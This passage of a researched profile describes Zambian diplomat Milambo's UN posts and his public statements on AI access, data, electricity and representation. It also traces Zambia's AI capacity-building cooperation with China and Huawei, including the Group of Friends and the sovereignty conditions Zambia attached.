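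His selection as a vice-president of a joint executive board in 2026 depended more on him personally. The board oversees the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the UN Population Fund (UNFPA), which works on reproductive health, and the UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS), which manages projects and purchasing. Each of the five regions has one place in the board's leadership, and the 2026 presidency went to Cornel Feruță of Romania, representing Eastern Europe. Africa's place could have gone to any of the board's eight African members. The African Group endorsed Milambo's nomination, according to the Zambia Mission's *Newsletter* (2026). But he was eligible only because Zambia was already on the board, in the second year of a two-year term.

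Accepting the post on 12 January 2026, Milambo said that the UN's development role needed protection and that the three agencies should concentrate on the people most in need. He also promised to help the president provide oversight and strategic direction. At the time, the UN was trying to cut costs and reorganise under a programme called UN80. According to the newsletter, Zambia would use its year in office to advance Africa's interests, which makes the role more openly regional than a co-facilitator's.

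He also co-chaired the 2026 UN forum on science, technology and innovation. At this annual meeting, governments, scientists, companies and civil society groups discuss how technology can help meet the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. Under the 2030 Agenda, which set those goals, two member states co-chair each forum and write a summary of the discussion. The post therefore gave Milambo influence over the programme and the written record, but not over binding decisions. The forum is part of the UN's Technology Facilitation Mechanism, which the Compromiso de Sevilla had promised to resource adequately.

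The fourth post is outside the UN. Milambo is an alternate member of a group that advises the Development Assistance Committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), where donor governments set the rules for what counts as aid. He represents the least developed countries, a UN category for the world's poorest and most vulnerable economies. Zambia was chairing the group of least developed countries in September 2025, when Foreign Minister Haimbe led its annual ministerial meeting. That may explain why the seat went to a Zambian, though the biography does not cover how he was selected.

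## What Milambo has said and done about AI

Milambo gave the fullest account of his own views on AI during a 19 September 2024 panel at the Carnegie Council, a New York institute for ethics in international affairs. He appeared as co-facilitator of the Compact, which governments adopted three days later, and spent part of his time defending it. His answers on inequality, data and electricity went beyond the Compact's text. He drew on economics and conditions in Zambia, and presented some answers as his personal perspective.

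### Unequal technology and the "empathy gap"

Milambo argued that over the past 1,000 years, and especially the last 200, a country's level of technology has determined its development and income, so unequal access to technology produces unequal incomes. He thought the moment was critical because AI, quantum computing and microchips were advancing quickly while 2.6 billion people were still offline. He counted Zambia among the countries lagging behind.

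Wealth also leads countries to use more technology, since they can afford more of it. But if Milambo is even partly right, poorer countries have a strong reason to want AI early, because starting late would lower their incomes for years.

Milambo also said that countries find it hard to agree because of an "empathy gap", which comes from knowing too little about each other's cultures and circumstances. He suggested that digital tools could narrow this gap, because online exchange would make people more aware of life elsewhere and help them understand it. Governments with more empathy, he argued, would find common positions more easily.

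Milambo phrased much of this as a question and gave no example of it happening. The negotiation he was then leading appears to have faced a different obstacle. The governments that rejected the third revision in July 2024 had conflicting interests, and more empathy seems unlikely to have settled their disputes.

### Who should sit on a scientific panel

The moderator, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, asked what form a scientific panel on AI should take and which pitfalls to avoid. Milambo worried most about insufficient representation. He wanted the new bodies to reflect countries that do not yet develop AI. He also wanted large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to represent more of the world's languages. He compared the problem with finance, where he said existing institutions do not reflect the world's diversity. He had worked at the World Bank for countries with very little voting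 power, though he didn't mention this.

Milambo also called the Scientific Panel's independence very important, so that its recommendations would reflect people who usually go unheard. Independence more often means freedom from pressure by governments and companies. The two aims can conflict, for example if governments fill national quotas with loyal experts. Vilas Dhar, a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, suggested in the same panel discussion how they might be reconciled. He argued that a few loud voices with commercial motives dominate what the public hears about AI, so bringing in scientists from more countries would improve the science. The Scientific Panel's rules on nationality and co-chairs provide some of what Milambo wanted.

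### Data, electricity and water

Asked about data governance, Milambo said that bias in data "translates into bias of the model". AI models tend to perform worse on languages and places that their training data barely covers. He feared that unequal access to data would lead to unequal development. He called for national data governance systems to work together, and praised the African Union's framework as a template for countries writing their own rules.

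Compatible rules are most useful to countries that already have data. Dhar pointed out that public datasets map rare earth deposits in fine detail but contain little about sources of safe drinking water, because the minerals are profitable. Someone has to pay to collect the missing data before any country can share it.

Milambo then said that Zambia, which was in a drought, had 17 hours of power cuts a day, leaving three to four hours of power. (The figures don't match, since 17 hours of cuts would leave seven.) He asked how such a country could attract a data centre, and said countries need to invest in infrastructure because nobody can have AI without the electricity to run a computer.

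He also raised concerns about the energy and water that data centres consume. He wanted people to examine how much they use, but admitted that he had no solution. Zambia gets most of its electricity from hydropower, so a data centre could bring investment but would compete with homes and businesses for scarce power in a dry year.

### The Group of Friends and its origin

Milambo's main continuing role in AI diplomacy is in the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia co-chair. A group of friends is an informal group of UN member states that promotes a shared cause. It can hold meetings, organise training and win support for proposals, but it cannot bind other countries.

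The group grew out of General Assembly resolution 78/311, which China led and the Assembly adopted by consensus in July 2024. According to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*, 143 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it. The resolution encourages international help for developing countries to build AI capacity and gain a greater say in AI governance. It also promotes "an open, fair and nondiscriminatory business environment". China had a commercial interest in such an environment because US export controls were restricting its access to advanced chips.

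China and Zambia hosted a high-level meeting on the subject at the UN that September. In her prepared speech, *Deputy Secretary-General's message to the High-Level Meeting on International Cooperation*, Mohammed greets Felix Mutati, Zambia's technology minister, as the country's representative. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented an AI capacity-building action plan there and proposed the Group of Friends.

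The group first met on 3 December 2024 at UN headquarters, with representatives of more than 80 countries attending, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France. A finance ministry official, rather than Milambo, spoke for Zambia. *China strives to facilitate global sharing of benefits from AI development* (He, 2024), a People's Daily article, names her as Prudence Kaoma, an acting permanent secretary, and reports that she urged countries to close the AI gap, support a key role for the UN in AI governance and back the group. Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* gives the same name and title, but China Daily attributes very similar remarks to another official, Emmanuel Pamu.

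In April 2025 China and Zambia sent questionnaires to UN members and international organisations, asking what they expected of the group. Fu (2025), in *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, reported many replies and promised regular activities based on them. A year later Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, reported four open meetings and three workshops in China for nearly 200 representatives of member states. Another workshop, for Africa and the Asia-Pacific, was planned with the UN's economic and social affairs department for the end of May 2026 in Zhejiang, China.

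The training has been modest in scale. It may also have slowed, because Fu had already counted more than 180 participants at two seminars by May 2025, though he may have counted differently.

### Milambo's speeches to the group

The group met on 6 May 2025, the day before the UN's annual science and technology forum. The two countries' missions organised the event with the China Association for Science and Technology, a national body for scientists and engineers. Milambo told the meeting that AI capacity-building could not be approached in isolation. *UN Group of Friends reiterates AI commitment* (Zhang, 2025) quotes him as saying it should be part of broader digital strategies, "aligned with national development priorities and implemented through genuine partnerships". The association's own account, *UN Hosts Meeting on AI Capacity-Building Cooperation* (2025), also highlights his remark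 about partnerships. Neither account explains what would make a partnership genuine. The phrase might mean that a donor should not choose the projects, but it does not commit China or anyone else to anything.

Another speaker, Gong Ke, a former president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, described a five-day course on AI for working engineers, which the federation had first run in Kenya that March. Its organisers hope to train more than 100,000 engineers in Africa within ten years.

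The group's meeting in May 2026 was on the theme of engineering. Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026) reports that Fu and Milambo co-chaired it on 5 May. *Zambia Reaffirms Commitment to Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at UN Event* (2026), by Zambia's Mission to the UN, dates the meeting 6 May but says it took place before the opening of that year's science and technology forum, which began on 6 May. The meeting was therefore probably on 5 May.

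Milambo argued that the question for developing countries is no longer whether to engage with AI but how to do so in a way that is inclusive, fair and consistent with their own development priorities. He called for investment in local engineers, technicians and institutions, a more specific proposal than in his 2025 speech. A project could be judged by whether local staff can run and adapt the system after the foreign supplier leaves. iAfrica reported that the investment would help developing countries shape how AI is deployed rather than just receive it. That is a fair reading of his argument, but the mission's statement does not attribute those words to him.

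Milambo served all member states as a co-facilitator of the Compact, but as a co-chair of the group he represents Zambia and promotes a cause. His speeches to the group are therefore better evidence of Zambia's position than the text of the Compact. They are also consistent with what he said at the Carnegie Council before the group existed, so they probably reflect his own views and not only his government's.

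### Does the group serve China's AI diplomacy?

Lingua Sinica, which tracks China's media and diplomatic activity abroad, sees the group as part of an effort to shape the rules for AI. It notes that Fu based the group's work on President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative. In its view, China uses terms such as "fairness and inclusiveness" and "multilateralism" to promote state-centred regulation as an alternative to Western leadership or to norms that stress individual rights.

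Chinese sources support much of this reading. The People's Daily article by He calls the group a "key component" in advancing China's action plan. Wang proposed the group, the workshops have taken place in China, and in May 2026 Fu again linked the group's work to Xi's initiatives.

The best reply is that the cause has support well beyond China's allies. The United States co-sponsored the resolution behind the group and attended its first meeting, as did the United Kingdom and France. CGTN's *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025) lists France and Brazil among more than 70 countries at the May 2025 meeting. Costa Rica and Spain, whose ambassadors were then leading the negotiations on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, also sent speakers.

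However, attending a meeting does not mean endorsing its hosts. Many governments evidently want help with AI, and China benefits from organising it. Zambia can want that help without sharing all of China's views on regulation. Turnout also appears to have fallen. Fudan University counted participants from more than 80 countries in December 2024, but from just over 50 countries and international organisations in May 2026.

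### Zambia's terms for working with China

In August, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Zambian Officials Set Sovereignty Conditions While Deepening AI Cooperation With China* that Zambia and China had opened talks on AI infrastructure, skills and locally tailored applications. As the title indicates, Zambian officials attached conditions on sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own data and systems. These conditions are government policy, and Milambo has not presented them as his own.

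The government has taken a similar approach with Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Under an agreement with the Smart Zambia Institute, the agency for digital government, Huawei will help bring AI-powered services to all 25 ministries and train 5,000 Zambian technology professionals by 2028, according to Zambia Monitor. ITWeb Africa's *Zambia signs pact with Huawei to drive AI-powered e-gov't* reports that Kasali Musenge, the government's chief technology officer, required every AI system the government uses to work with the national digital architecture, protect data sovereignty and be secure by design. Musenge also called dependence on outside technical expertise a risk to sovereignty.

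The agreement includes a national data centre that Zambia and Huawei will fund together, so that critical data can stay in the country, according to Biometric Update's *Zambia deepens digital sovereignty push with Huawei AI partnership*. Storing data in Zambia gives Zambian courts and regulators more authority over it. But the country will still have the dependence Musenge described if only Huawei's staff can maintain the equipment. The 5,000 training places matter for that reason, and they are close to what Milambo asked for in New York.

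Cooperation between Zambia and China on AI has continued to grow. Zambia's Mulungushi University opened Africa's first Confucius Institute devoted to AI on 26 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI-focused Confucius Institute to advance Zambia-China cooperation* (2026). Confucius Institutes are Chinese-backed centres that usually teach language and culture. A week later, Huawei and the Smart Zambia Institute began training officials in Lusaka, according to Xinhua's *Huawei launches program to boost Zambia's AI capacity in public services* (2026). The course covers the national AI strategy, language models, data centres and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

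It is harder to tell how firmly Zambia will hold to its conditions. In *Chinese Digital Engagement in Zambia*, Li (2026) used interviews and visits between 2017 and 2023 to study how a change of government affected Zambian officials' freedom to manoeuvre in Chinese digital projects. That freedom depends on politics in Lusaka as well as on pressure from Beijing. Lingua Sinica lists a case in which China's embassy pressed Zambia to cancel RightsCon 2026, a conference on human rights and technology.

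China has also founded a body outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing it, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Ten of them are African, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. The ministry's announcement names only some of the signatories and does not name Zambia, so it is unconfirmed whether Zambia is a founding member. Membership would be the Zambian government's decision and would not show what Milambo thinks of the organisation.

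### Safety and severe risks

Milambo mentioned safety only briefly at the Carnegie Council. After explaining how digital tools might increase empathy, he endorsed a warning from Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, that safeguards must ensure the technology serves everyone. He did not describe the safeguards or the harms they should prevent.

Only Eneström raised human control of AI. She said the Compact included it and that the issue extended to military uses, which other parts of the Pact for the Future addressed. This is weak evidence of a difference between the two ambassadors. An ethicist in the audience had asked how human moral judgement would remain part of AI development, and another person had asked what the negotiations had lost. In the closing round, Milambo spoke first and took the second question, and Eneström then answered both.

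On the panel, Milambo did not discuss loss of control (AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop), catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to develop a biological weapon, or military AI. The published accounts of his speeches in May 2025 and May 2026 do not report any comments from him on these subjects either. All member states committed to "robust human oversight" in the Compact, but that does not show Milambo's own position.

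The focus on capacity-building only partly explains this silence. At the group's first meeting, Fu said that AI "must always be under human control". In May 2025 Zimbabwe's ambassador, Taonga Mushayavanhu, stressed ethical human oversight at the event where Milambo spoke about partnerships. Milambo may well share these concerns, but in public he has given priority to access and representation.

On 31 May 2024, Milambo attended a closed-door roundtable in Singapore on digitally inclusive communities, as co-facilitator of the Compact. The Permanent Mission of Zambia to the United Nations writes that he "set the tone" but does not report what he said. It is unclear whether he spoke at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Its agenda included safety and human oversight, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The co-chairs who opened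 the session closest to his interests were Senegal's communications minister and the head of the Diplo Foundation, according to the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026), a machine transcript.

More than one person has spoken for Zambia on weapons. Milambo addressed the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, on nuclear disarmament on 17 October 2023 (Milambo, 2023). Two years later Ireen Musonda, a defence ministry official, addressed the same committee on conventional weapons. *Statement by Ms. Ireen Musonda* (Musonda, 2025) begins with armed conflict, organised crime and underdevelopment. A Zambian statement on military AI in that committee would be government policy, whoever delivered it.
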